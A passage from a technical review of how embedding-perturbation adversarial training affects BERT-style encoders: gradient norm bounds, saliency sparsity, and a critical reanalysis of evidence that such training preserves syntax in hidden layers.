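When the bound applies to the whole text, all three patterns receive the same penalty, so training does not favor concentrating the gradient on one word. When the bound applies to each token, the penalty is 7 for the spread-out pattern and 5 for both concentrated ones. For gradients with the same overall norm, the penalty for an even spread over n tokens is √n times the penalty for a gradient on a single token, or about seven times as large in a 50-token text.

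The last column shows a complication that images don't have. A bound on each coordinate favours gradients with few nonzero coordinates, regardless of which tokens those coordinates belong to. The penalty for the pattern (3, 4) and (0, 0) is 7, although only one token has a nonzero gradient. In an image, a coordinate is one colour channel of one pixel, so a gradient with few large coordinates looks sparse to a viewer. Token saliency reduces each token's 768 coordinates to one number, which hides any sparsity among them.

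A bound on the whole text could even spread saliency out. Suppose two words always occur together, and a linear model fits the data only if their gradients add up to 7. The whole-text penalty is √(3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.9 if the gradient is split evenly and 7 if it is all on one word. With a bound on each token, the penalty is 7 either way. This is the difference between ridge regression, which shares weight among correlated features, and the lasso, which tends to select a few.

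Most of the text methods, including TAVAT, use the whole-text bound. *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) came closer to a per-token bound by starting from noise vectors that all have length 0.001.

### Smaller gradients with the same ranking

A penalty on gradient size can also shrink every token's gradient by the same factor. If two tokens' gradient sizes fall from 3 and 4 to 1.5 and 2, the second token still ranks first, with 57% of the total. A heat map that rescales saliency to a fixed colour range would look identical, and a deletion test would remove the tokens in the same order. A drop in the average gradient norm is therefore not evidence of better explanations.

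The penalty may not even shrink the gradient that people use for explanations. Adversarial training penalises the gradient of the loss, whereas saliency usually comes from an output score. For two classes, let z be the log-odds of the correct label and p its probability. Then

$$\|\nabla L\|=(1-p)\,\|\nabla z\|$$

If ‖∇z‖ is 5 and p is 0.9, the loss gradient has length 0.5. Raising p to 0.99 cuts this to 0.05, even if ∇z does not change. So a model can reduce the first-order penalty by becoming more confident on its training texts, without changing a saliency map computed from the log-odds.

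The penalty also applies only at the training examples. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* found that gradient properties did not generalise well in its image experiments. It suggests that networks tend to return to gradients like those of an untrained network away from the training set. This could matter for encoders too, because people mostly want explanations for new texts, though the finding concerns images.

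### Where the approximation fails

The formula is exact only for an infinitely small radius. In the example with p = 0.99 and ‖∇z‖ = 5, it predicts that a perturbation of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005, which is close to the true rise of 0.0065 if z is linear nearby. For a perturbation of length 1, it predicts a rise of 0.05, but on the same assumption the true rise is 0.91 because the perturbation changes the model's prediction to the wrong label. High confidence gives little protection at that distance, so the model has to reduce ∇z itself to limit the loss. A larger radius could therefore affect saliency in ways that a tiny one would not.

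Taking several steps causes another departure, because each new gradient comes from a different point. FreeLB also averages the loss over all its intermediate points. Zhu and colleagues describe this as making the model invariant to perturbations under up to K different norm constraints, where PGD uses only one. If the gradient stayed constant, the random start would contribute nothing on average, and each later copy would add α‖g‖ to the one before. The averaged penalty would be

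$$\frac{K-1}{2}\,\alpha\,\|g\|$$

With the MNLI settings (K = 2, α = 0.1), this is 0.05‖g‖, a quarter of the 0.2‖g‖ one would expect from the radius. *Searching for an Effective Defender* describes FreeLB++ as removing the norm bound, so that the number and size of the steps determine how far the perturbation can go.

Virtual adversarial training and SMART have no first-order term at all. With two classes, the second-order term of the virtual adversarial penalty is

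$$\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla z\|_2^2$$

This contains the square of the same whole-text length as before, so it still does not favour concentration on a few tokens. For SMART, the coordinate bound and the symmetrised divergence give ε²p(1−p)‖∇z‖₁² instead. Jiang and colleagues say their regulariser measures local Lipschitz continuity, or how fast the output can change near the input. They thus aimed explicitly for a smooth output, but a smooth gradient is a different property, which requires low curvature.

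For more than two classes, Cheng and colleagues connect the divergence penalty to the Jacobian J, the matrix that holds one input gradient for each class probability. By a standard inequality between divergence and distance, they show that, for small perturbations,

$$\varepsilon^2\|J\|_{\mathrm{sp}}^2\;\lesssim\;2\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(X+\delta)\big)$$

The spectral norm ‖J‖ₛₚ is the largest factor by which J can stretch a perturbation. Keeping the divergence small therefore limits the stretch in the most sensitive direction, but does not control how that direction is divided among the tokens. A family of divergences has the same second-order form, in which each class's gradient is weighted in inverse proportion to the class's probability.

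Their experiments suggest that this weighting matters. They fine-tuned BERT-base on two question-answering datasets, MNLI and SST-2 film reviews, using either virtual adversarial training or a direct penalty on the summed squares of the entries of J. The direct penalty lowered the average score by 0.7 points relative to ordinary fine-tuning, mostly because of a drop from 76.5 to 74.2 on SQuAD 2.0, where some questions have no answer. Virtual adversarial training with the KL divergence raised the average by 1.4 points. On HANS, a test set on which models that rely on word overlap do poorly, ordinary fine-tuning scored 58.4%, the direct penalty 62.6% and virtual adversarial training 67.7%. Uniform shrinking of the gradients therefore seems a poor explanation for the accuracy gains from virtual adversarial training, although these scores do not show what happened to the gradients themselves.

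### Clearer saliency maps for images

The hope that adversarial training would improve explanations came mainly from plots of image classifiers' gradients. The gradients of ordinary classifiers often looked like scattered noise, while those of adversarially trained classifiers tended to follow the outlines of objects. Kim, Seo and Jeon, in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, attribute this effect to gradients that lie closer to the image manifold, roughly the set of natural-looking images. They also found a trade-off between test accuracy and gradient interpretability.

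Much of the early evidence was visual. In *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues judged that earlier work had shown the connection between robustness and interpretable gradients "mostly qualitatively". They tested the reverse direction, whether interpretable gradients make a network more robust, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They trained a robust network with ℓ2-bounded perturbations, which limit the length of the perturbation over the whole image, and extracted its saliency maps. They then trained a new network without adversarial examples, adding loss terms that kept its gradients small and aligned them with those maps. The new network resisted attacks better than one trained only to have small gradients. This supports a link between gradient direction and robustness, although the target maps came from a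 robust network and may have transferred properties other than interpretability.

*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) measured the apparent sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal attribution and approaches 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of it. Training with ℓ∞-bounded perturbations, which limit the change to each pixel separately, produced sparser attributions. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, and penalizing the ℓ1 norm is a standard way to obtain sparse solutions.

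### An explanation through the ℓ1 norm

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) turns this intuition into a theorem for two-layer networks with two classes. The theorem applies as the numbers of training examples and neurons grow without limit while the perturbation radius and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shrink at matched rates. In that limit, training selects, from the most accurate possible classifiers, one that minimises the average dual norm of the input gradient plus a measure of the network's complexity. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm. The gradient of a linear classifier with weight vector w is w everywhere, so the expression reduces to ‖w‖₁ + a‖w‖₂ for some constant a, which is known to favour sparse weights.

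The theorem covers a variant of adversarial training that matches standard adversarial training only for certain losses. It also requires weight decay comparable in strength to the adversarial penalty. A twelve-layer encoder with self-attention is far from meeting these assumptions.

Their experiments extend to deeper networks. One sparsity measure they use is the share of gradient components below a fixed threshold, which uniform shrinkage would increase on its own. They therefore also report Hoyer sparsity, which doesn't change when all components shrink by the same factor. For a vector v with d components, it is

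$$\frac{\sqrt d-\|v\|_1/\|v\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}$$

The score equals 1 when only one component is nonzero and 0 when all components have the same size. For example, token gradient sizes of (3, 4) give a score of 0.03, and sizes of (5, 0) give a score of 1.

In two-layer networks trained to distinguish frogs from ships, the Hoyer sparsity of input gradients was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay. It was 0.20 after ℓ∞ adversarial training and 0.22 with the variant from the theorem. Larger perturbation radii also gave higher sparsity in the image classifiers ResNet18 (on CIFAR-10) and ResNet50 (on ImageNet). Most gradient components in the adversarially trained ResNet50 were close to zero, but very few were exactly zero, so the gradients were only loosely sparse.

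The result most relevant to text comes from a control experiment in which Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 perturbations. The gradients' ℓ1 norm changed, but their Hoyer sparsity did not rise and even fell as the perturbation radius grew. FreeLB, virtual adversarial training and the original single-step method of Miyato and colleagues all use ℓ2 bounds over the whole text. If encoders behave like this image network, these methods should not make saliency sparser. SMART uses an ℓ∞ bound, like the image experiments that increased sparsity, but any sparsity it produced would be in the embedding coordinates and might not appear across tokens.

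Sparsity and visual clarity are also not quite the same. Noack and colleagues used saliency maps from ℓ2 training as targets and considered them more human-like than maps from ordinary networks. An ℓ2 bound might therefore improve saliency maps without making them sparser.

### Sharper maps that can be less stable

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared ordinary and ℓ∞ adversarial training on three image datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easy ImageNet classes). They used a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST and ResNets for the others. For each dataset, they averaged results over 1,000 test images that all their models classified correctly. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result after ordinary training, then after adversarial training.

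| Dataset and attribution | Gini index (higher is sparser) | Relative output stability (lower is better) | Deletion test (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 0.54, 0.74 | 11.03, 13.12 | 0.22, 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.77, 0.83 | 7.26, 9.19 | 0.32, 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.49, 0.68 | 2.33, 2.55 | 0.20, 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 0.61, 0.71 | 4.25, 4.48 | 0.42, 0.49 |
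| ImageNette, gradient | 0.51, 0.53 | 2.74, 2.88 | 0.13, 0.13 |
| ImageNette, integrated gradients | 0.63, 0.66 | 5.56, 5.60 | 0.33, 0.40 |

The maps became sparser in every case, and they changed less when the researchers added random noise to the image. But relative output stability, which compares the change in a map with the change in the network's output scores, got worse in every case, so a map could change noticeably while the outputs hardly changed.

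Part of this deterioration may be a product of the measure. Adversarial training makes the outputs change less, so the ratio can get worse even if the maps move no more than before. Still, there is no guarantee that a small gradient is a steady one. For a single-layer model f(x) = H(⟨w, x⟩), Bhusal and colleagues show that

$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|\le\max|H''|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|$$

The first-order penalty acts on the slope H′ and can leave the curvature, given by the second derivative H″, high. Adding a block that blurs the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training improved relative output stability in all six comparisons and kept nearly all of the sparsity.

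Deletion test scores improved in three of the six comparisons, fell by 0.01 in two and stayed the same in one. The difference was larger in ratings by 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who judged gradient maps on a five-point scale. With adversarial training, the average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision rose from 2.08 to 2.99, and the average rating for trust rose from 2.02 to 3.08. These ratings measure plausibility. On Fashion-MNIST, one of the two datasets in the study, the deletion test provided no evidence that the preferred maps were more faithful.

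Accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette. The text methods use perturbations mild enough to improve accuracy, so they may change gradients less. But Lunk and colleagues found sparser gradients even at small ℓ∞ radii that left accuracy about the same, so gradients can become sparser without a large loss of accuracy.

### The missing measurements in text encoders

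No published study appears to have compared text encoders trained with and without embedding perturbations on the size, smoothness or concentration over tokens of their input gradients, though several have made similar comparisons.

Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?*, come closest to a direct measurement. They used ℓ2 perturbations and computed how strongly each word's embedding affects the hidden vectors of the other words, and found that a few words dominated less after adversarial training. This is the opposite of what the sparse image maps would suggest, and fits better with the tendency of a whole-text bound to spread gradients out. However, they measured the gradients of hidden vectors' lengths rather than of predictions, so a word could affect other words' vectors less and still decide the label. They also warn that richer representations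 may conflict with the goal of sparse attributions.

*Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2021) computes the gradient of the prediction for each word, but only to correlate it with attention weights. The correlation stays the same if all gradients shrink by the same factor, and it can rise because attention changed, even if the gradients did not. In *A Visual Interpretation-Based Self-Improved Classification System Using Virtual Adversarial Training*, Jiang, Kamei and colleagues (2023) plotted integrated gradients for BERT spam classifiers, some trained with virtual adversarial training. They show word attributions for a single tweet and discuss the effect of adding a sentiment tag to the input, not that of the perturbations.

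*From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jukić and Šnajder, 2024) targets smoothness directly by penalising both the Jacobian (slope) and the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, which captures curvature) of each layer's representations with respect to the token embeddings. The method estimates their size from random projections, since the full matrices would take too much computation. It improved accuracy and calibration on GLUE. But the training uses no adversarial perturbation, and the experiments were mainly on OPT and LLaMA-2, which read text from left to right, unlike BERT.

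The missing experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could fine-tune encoders with and without perturbations, compute the gradient of the same output score on held-out texts, and report the average gradient length separately from a scale-free measure such as the Hoyer sparsity of the per-token gradient lengths. Running the experiment with both a whole-text bound and a per-token bound on the perturbations would test the prediction that only the per-token bound concentrates saliency on fewer words.

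## Syntax, rank and word influence in BERT's hidden layers

There is more evidence about how embedding perturbations change BERT's hidden layers than about how they change its input gradients, but nearly all of it comes from one study. Ebrahimi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with and without perturbations and compared the resulting models on grammar tests, probes and some measures of their own. They concluded that ordinary fine-tuning lets a few words that indicate the label dominate a sentence's representation. They argued that adversarial training limits the influence of those words and so preserves some of the syntax BERT learned in pretraining. Their measurements support the claim about dominant words better than the claim about syntax.

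### How the models were trained

All the models started from the same pretrained BERT-base and learned to classify single texts. Each made 6,000 updates on batches of 32 texts, or 192,000 texts in total. This amounts to very different numbers of passes through the four datasets:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Training texts | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | Which of 14 categories an encyclopedia entry belongs to | 560,000 | 0.3 |
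| SUBJ | Whether a sentence is subjective or objective | 9,000 | 21 |
| AG News | Which of four topics a news item is about | 120,000 | 1.6 |
| MR | Whether a film review is positive or negative | about 10,000 | about 19 |

The main adversarial models used PGD with 20 steps, each a fifth of the radius long, and updated the weights only on the loss at the final perturbation. The radii, between 0.1 and 0.4, are similar to FreeLB's, but FreeLB takes only two or three steps on GLUE and stays well within its radius, whereas 20 steps are enough to reach the limit. These results may therefore not apply to the milder methods that people mostly used.

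Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained models with a single step, which may have been close to training on random noise. Their pseudocode divides the random starting perturbation by the square root of the number of tokens, not of the number of embedding coordinates, so with 768 coordinates per token it is about 16 times as long as the radius. After one gradient step and a projection, the gradient part of the perturbation is only about a sixteenth of the radius. Over 20 steps, the gradient can replace the noise.

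Two choices affect how reliable the results are. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose the radius, separately from the weights, by performance on one of the grammar tests they report. They also trained each model only once and averaged the ten checkpoints with the highest development accuracy, which smooths out variation within a run but doesn't show how much a second run would differ.

### Distance from the original BERT

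The first test measures how much fine-tuning changes BERT's predictions of masked words. For each development text, Ebrahimi and colleagues masked one word at a time and computed the symmetrised KL divergence between the predictions of the original and the fine-tuned model. The divergence grew throughout training, but the 20-step models stayed closer to the original than the ordinarily fine-tuned ones on all four datasets, and the one-step models did so on all but DBpedia, even though nothing in the training objective rewards staying close.

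This doesn't show that the closer models retain more information, because the predictions pass through BERT's language-modelling head, which fine-tuning on labels does not train. If fine-tuning merely rotated the final vectors, the head would make worse predictions from them even though they still contained the same information.

The second test shuffles the words of each text. The more a model relies on word order, rather than just on which words are present, the more accuracy it should lose.

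| Dataset | Normal order: ordinary | Normal order: 20 steps | Shuffled: ordinary | Shuffled: 1 step | Shuffled: 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 99.37 | 99.33 | 94.57 | 94.43 | 93.95 |
| SUBJ | 96.76 | 96.47 | 81.21 | 77.70 | 72.62 |
| AG News | 94.34 | 93.72 | 90.24 | 89.43 | 88.63 |
| MR | 87.05 | 86.94 | 71.25 | 71.90 | 68.55 |

Shuffling the words lowers the ordinary model's score on SUBJ by 15.6 points and the 20-step model's by 23.9. The two drops differ by less than 3 points on MR and by about 1 point or less on the other two datasets. The 20-step models seem to depend more on word order, but a model that uses no grammar could also fail on shuffled text because such text is unlike anything in its training data.

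On normal text, Ebrahimi and colleagues' 20-step models are slightly less accurate than the ordinary ones on all four datasets, though the one-step model improved on SUBJ, from 96.76 to 97.10. The 20-step results fit poorly with their conjecture that preserving syntax is key to the success of adversarial training.

### Grammatical and ungrammatical pairs

The next test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". Ebrahimi and colleagues masked that word and counted how often the language-modelling head scored the correct word higher than the incorrect one. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, then after 20-step adversarial training. The first two tests come from a collection by Marvin and Linzen, and the other six from BLiMP, a larger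 benchmark of such pairs.

| Test | Original BERT | DBpedia | SUBJ | AG News | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement (Marvin and Linzen) | 91.0 | 88.7, 89.4 | 90.7, 90.1 | 90.6, 91.7 | 78.2, 88.3 |
| Anaphora agreement (Marvin and Linzen) | 95.3 | 95.1, 93.5 | 73.7, 89.4 | 65.0, 90.7 | 69.5, 90.0 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 90.9 | 90.4, 91.7 | 88.9, 91.8 | 90.2, 91.3 | 87.7, 90.9 |
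| Determiner-noun agreement | 98.4 | 98.2, 97.5 | 96.0, 97.0 | 96.8, 97.9 | 92.8, 97.6 |
| Anaphora agreement | 97.2 | 98.2, 98.3 | 88.9, 96.1 | 95.0, 98.1 | 89.9, 95.5 |
| Argument structure | 81.6 | 77.6, 77.6 | 78.0, 79.0 | 77.9, 79.1 | 74.4, 75.7 |
| Irregular forms | 97.2 | 95.0, 95.1 | 93.8, 95.9 | 95.5, 97.3 | 85.2, 95.2 |
| Island effects | 76.4 | 77.4, 75.1 | 84.4, 84.0 | 78.8, 85.6 | 76.0, 81.6 |

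The adversarial model scores higher in 22 of 24 comparisons on SUBJ, AG News and MR, but in only 4 of 8 on DBpedia. This may be because the ordinary DBpedia model had lost little compared with the original BERT. On both anaphora tests, for instance, the two score about the same.

The most striking result is for anaphora in models fine-tuned on AG News, where accuracy on the Marvin and Linzen collection is 65.0 with ordinary fine-tuning and 90.7 with adversarial training. This gain of 25.7 points is the source of the "38%" relative improvement in the paper's abstract. But Ebrahimi and colleagues also tuned the radius on this collection. On BLiMP's test of the same phenomenon, the same two models score 95.0 and 98.1, a gain of 3.1 points. The gain is also smaller on BLiMP for models fine-tuned on SUBJ (7.2 points, compared with 15.7) and MR (5.6, compared with 20.5).

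Tuning on four radii probably can't produce a 25-point gain by itself, but the BLiMP results are a fairer estimate of the effect. Averaged over the six BLiMP tests, the gain is 5.1 points on MR, 2.5 on AG News and 2.3 on SUBJ, with a loss of 0.3 on DBpedia.

The results on island effects are a reason for caution about what these scores measure. Islands are constructions from which a question word cannot move, as in the ungrammatical "What did he leave because she said?" Ordinary fine-tuning on SUBJ raises BERT's score on them by 8 points, although learning to sort sentences into subjective and objective can hardly have taught it this rule. Some of the scores must therefore change for reasons other than knowledge of syntax. BLiMP also covers only part of English syntax. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 papers, notes that BLiMP favours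 phenomena that fit easily into minimal pairs and gives equal weight to cases that may differ in difficulty.

### Reading parses from the vectors

Linear probes avoid the problem with the language-modelling head, because each probe is trained from scratch on a particular model's vectors. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained probes for three tasks: labelling each word's part of speech, labelling the grammatical relation between two words, and finding each word's head in the parse tree. In "I hate the movie", for example, the head of "the" is "movie" and the head of "movie" is "hate". The parsing score is the percentage of words whose head the probe finds correctly.

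With vectors from the last layer, the adversarial models score higher in all 12 comparisons, this time including DBpedia:

| Probe | Original BERT | DBpedia | SUBJ | AG News | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.7 | 93.6, 93.9 | 92.7, 93.3 | 91.7, 93.1 | 90.9, 93.3 |
| Grammatical relation | 92.1 | 90.5, 91.2 | 89.7, 90.6 | 88.2, 89.8 | 87.5, 90.3 |
| Parsing | 79.3 | 74.9, 76.4 | 72.7, 74.8 | 69.7, 74.0 | 66.6, 74.2 |

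On MR, ordinary fine-tuning lowers parsing accuracy by 12.7 points, while adversarial training lowers it by 5.1. This 7.6-point difference is the "11%" given in the abstract. On DBpedia and SUBJ, adversarial training prevents only about a third of the loss.

In every model, parsing scores peak at the eighth layer and drop most sharply over the last two. At the eighth layer, ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning differ by only a little over one point for some models, and the adversarial DBpedia model beats the original BERT by 1.4 points. Ordinary fine-tuning thus mostly damages the layers closest to the classifier. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried more powerful probes with a nonlinear layer of adjustable size. At every size, the original BERT did best and the ordinarily fine-tuned models did worst.

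Some of these gaps are small enough to be noise. *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models* (Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2022) repeated some of its probing experiments on BERT-base with three random seeds, and accuracy stayed within about one point. It used different probes, so this is only a rough guide. By that standard, the parsing gaps on AG News and MR are large enough to trust, but the part-of-speech gap of 0.3 points on DBpedia is not.

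The choice of checkpoints may also confound the comparison. In one test by Mehrafarin and colleagues, a probe has to detect whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. Fine-tuning on all of MNLI lowered the probe's accuracy at the last layer by 19.5 points, but fine-tuning on 1,000 examples lowered it by only 3.1. When they kept the number of updates equal, training sets of different sizes gave results within 3 points of each other. So if the adversarial models reached their ten best checkpoints earlier in training than the ordinary models, they would have lost less syntax for that reason alone. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the masked-word distances show a gap as training progresses.

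### Replacing a layer with one or two directions

Ebrahimi and colleagues suspected that ordinary fine-tuning makes the vectors of different words in a sentence too similar. If one word dominates, every position holds nearly the same information. To test this, they simplified the output of one layer and measured how much accuracy the model lost.

For a text of n tokens, a layer's output is a matrix H with n rows and 768 columns. Singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple matrices in order of size:

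$$H=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$$

Keeping only the first term gives the closest rank-1 approximation, in which every token's vector is a multiple of v₁. Keeping two terms makes each vector a mixture of v₁ and v₂. If two tokens have vectors (3, 0) and (4, 0), the rank-1 approximation is exact. If they have (3, 0) and (0, 4), the approximation keeps the second vector and replaces the first with zeros.

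The experiment changed only one layer's output, replacing it with its rank-1 or rank-2 version before passing it to the next layer. The adversarial and ordinary models had very similar accuracy without this change, but the adversarial models had lower accuracy with it, most clearly in the middle layers. Ebrahimi and colleagues infer that the adversarial models' representations are more complex and contain more information. This fits with Aghajanyan and colleagues' concern that ordinary fine-tuning makes representations collapse.

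The test's advantage over probes is that it changes the representation and measures the effect on the prediction. When accuracy falls, the later layers must have been using something that the replacement removed or distorted. But the test doesn't show whether they were using syntax, and it doesn't measure rank directly. An adversarially trained model could have the same singular values as an ordinary one but lose more accuracy when its input is heavily altered. Reporting σ₁² as a share of the sum of all the σᵢ² would show whether the vectors point in more varied directions.

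### Which words influence which vectors

The last group of measures looks at the influence of individual words. If $x_j$ is the embedding of word j and $h_i^l$ is the vector of word i at layer l, the influence of j on i is

$$S_{ij}^l=\left\|\frac{\partial\|h_i^l\|}{\partial x_j}\right\|$$

for every pair of different words. (The paper prints $x_i$ in the denominator, but its description of the score requires $x_j$.) The inner norm is the length of the hidden vector, so the score gives how fast that length can change as the embedding of word j moves.

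Ebrahimi and colleagues use these scores to build a tree for each text. They make the word with the largest total influence the root and rescale the scores so that the influences on each word sum to one. They then use the Chu–Liu/Edmonds algorithm to find the tree with the largest total influence, where every word except the root has exactly one parent.

If "hate" has the strongest influence on each of the other words in "I hate the movie", the tree is a star, with all three words attached directly to "hate". Its depth is 1 and its branching factor, the largest number of children of any word, is 3. If "movie" instead has the strongest influence on "the", then "the" is attached to "movie", the depth rises to 2 and the branching factor falls to 2.

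The adversarial models had deeper trees and smaller branching factors at every layer. For three film reviews in the paper, the ordinary MR model produced star-shaped trees centered on "tentative", "stunning" and "price", while the adversarial model's trees had depths of 2, 3 and 2.

A further measure summarises the whole graph of influences without choosing a tree. Adding the score matrix to its transpose gives a symmetric matrix A of connection strengths. With D as the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the graph Laplacian is

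$$L=D-A$$

Its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, limits the total connection strength between the two groups in any split of the words. For n words, this total is at most nλ_max/4. The eigenvalue is large when a few words have most of the connections, because separating those words from the rest cuts nearly all the connections.

In the four-word example, λ_max is 2.67 when all the words influence each other equally. If only "hate" influences the other three words, and those three influence "hate" equally, λ_max is 5.33, twice as large. The difference is much greater in longer texts. With 20 words, the two values are 2.1 and 21.

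In the experiments, the eigenvalue rose towards the higher layers. It was larger in the ordinary models than in the adversarial ones, which stayed closer to the original BERT. On every dataset except DBpedia, the fine-tuned models moved further from the original in the last three layers, roughly where parsing accuracy also falls fastest.

These results all suggest that a few words dominate less, but the trees and the eigenvalues are computed from the same scores and so share their weaknesses. The scores measure changes in a vector's length, so they miss any influence that changes only its direction. This is a serious limitation in BERT, because each layer ends by rescaling every vector to a fixed length, then multiplying each coordinate by a learned factor and adding a learned offset. If the factors were all equal and the offsets zero, no word could change any vector's length, and every score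 would be zero. The scores therefore capture a word's influence only to the extent that unequal factors and nonzero offsets turn it into a change of length.

Ebrahimi and colleagues interpret deeper trees as a sign of sensitivity to hierarchy, but they did not compare the trees with grammatical parses. Randomly scattered scores would also produce trees deeper than a star, so a deeper tree is not necessarily more grammatical. Depth is better evidence that no single word dominates than that the model represents the structure of the sentence.

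Ebrahimi and colleagues warn that less dominance may conflict with sparse attributions. Whether the two conflict depends on the final CLS vector. An influence score adapted to the output at that position would show directly whether the label depends on more words.

### Whether the model uses the syntax

The probes in this comparison don't show whether later layers use the syntactic information. This limitation is common. Graichen and colleagues found that only 19% of the syntax studies they reviewed intervened on models to test for causes. A better experiment would remove the directions a probe uses to recover the parse, then compare how much classification accuracy each kind of model loses.

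Probes can also score well for the wrong reasons. In *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021) found that scores on one family of grammatical probes barely changed even when the encoder was forced to learn wrong correlations, and that the probes were susceptible to spurious cues in the probing data.

One such cue could be the identity of the word. A probe can often predict from "the" alone that it is an article attached to the next noun. If ordinary fine-tuning overwrites the vector for "the" with information about "stunning", and adversarial training limits that overwriting, the adversarially trained model retains more of the cue. The higher probe scores would then arise because a few words dominate the other vectors less, without any separate preservation of grammar.

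Some evidence suggests that syntactic probes depend on particular words. In *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2022) replaced words with others of the same part of speech, which mostly preserved sentence structure. Syntactic probes on BERT were about as brittle under these changes as probes on older embeddings that give a word the same vector in every sentence. Running the same substitutions on ordinary and adversarially trained models would help show how much probe results reflect sentence structure and how much they reflect memorized words.

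The HANS results of Cheng and colleagues are the best evidence that perturbations affect how a model uses structure. Virtual adversarial training made BERT more accurate on HANS, which a model can't solve by looking at the vocabulary alone. But Cheng and colleagues did not probe the hidden layers, and Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test on HANS, so nobody has shown that models that score higher on parsing probes also do better on HANS.

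### Later evidence on hidden layers

No later study appears to have repeated this comparison with several training runs, a radius chosen independently of the grammar tests, or FreeLB and SMART at their usual settings. Despite the proposed explanation, *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) still describes the source of the accuracy gains as an open question. Researchers continued to use the methods without examining the hidden layers. For example, *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) applies FreeLB to a multilingual encoder and reports the same task score as with a KL-divergence penalty that requires less computation.

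Suitable tools for a follow-up exist. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two models arrange the same texts in the same way relative to one another. If X and Y contain the two models' vectors for those texts, with the average vector subtracted from each, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating or uniformly scaling one model's vectors leaves the value unchanged, so CKA could distinguish a layer that has merely rotated from one that has changed its structure. *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (2023) uses it to compare each layer before and after ordinary fine-tuning, and *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses it to compare models trained with and without noise. The same measurement on adversarially trained encoders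 would answer the objection to the masked-word test.

Work on word-substitution adversarial training appears to contradict Ebrahimi and colleagues' conclusion. Dong, Lin and colleagues (*How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, 2021) argue that adversarial fine-tuning makes a model forget more of its pretraining. On IMDB reviews, the more they emphasized resisting substitutions, the further the model's weights ended up from their pretrained values.

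The two results can both be true. The studies used different kinds of perturbation, and Dong and colleagues measured distance between weights, while Ebrahimi and colleagues measured distance between predictions. A model's weights can change a lot without changing its predictions much, and Dong and colleagues call the distance between weights an imperfect proxy. They note that adversarial fine-tuning often needs several times as many updates. Ebrahimi and colleagues gave every model the same number.

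Their remedy suggests that keeping pretrained features helps with robustness. They added an objective that rewarded the model for producing features that could be used to predict the original BERT's features. Under one substitution attack on IMDB, this raised BERT's accuracy from 74.8% to 77.2%, while a penalty that instead pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values gave 73.9%.

*Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024) offers a geometric explanation of the accuracy gains instead of a syntactic one. It uses the distances from each text to its two nearest neighbours to estimate each layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of variables needed to describe how texts differ there. The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first in one dimension, but only about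 7% farther in ten.

In BERT and RoBERTa, this dimension fell from the lower layers to the higher ones, while in image models it rose relative to the width of the layer. Altinisik and colleagues argue that perturbing an encoder's input therefore tends to produce vectors that still resemble those of real texts, which helps accuracy. Perturbing a higher layer, they argue, produces less natural vectors and helps robustness. This would explain why adversarial training improves accuracy for text encoders but not for image models. The explanation is compatible with the rank experiment, which concerns how much token vectors vary within a single text, not how much texts vary.

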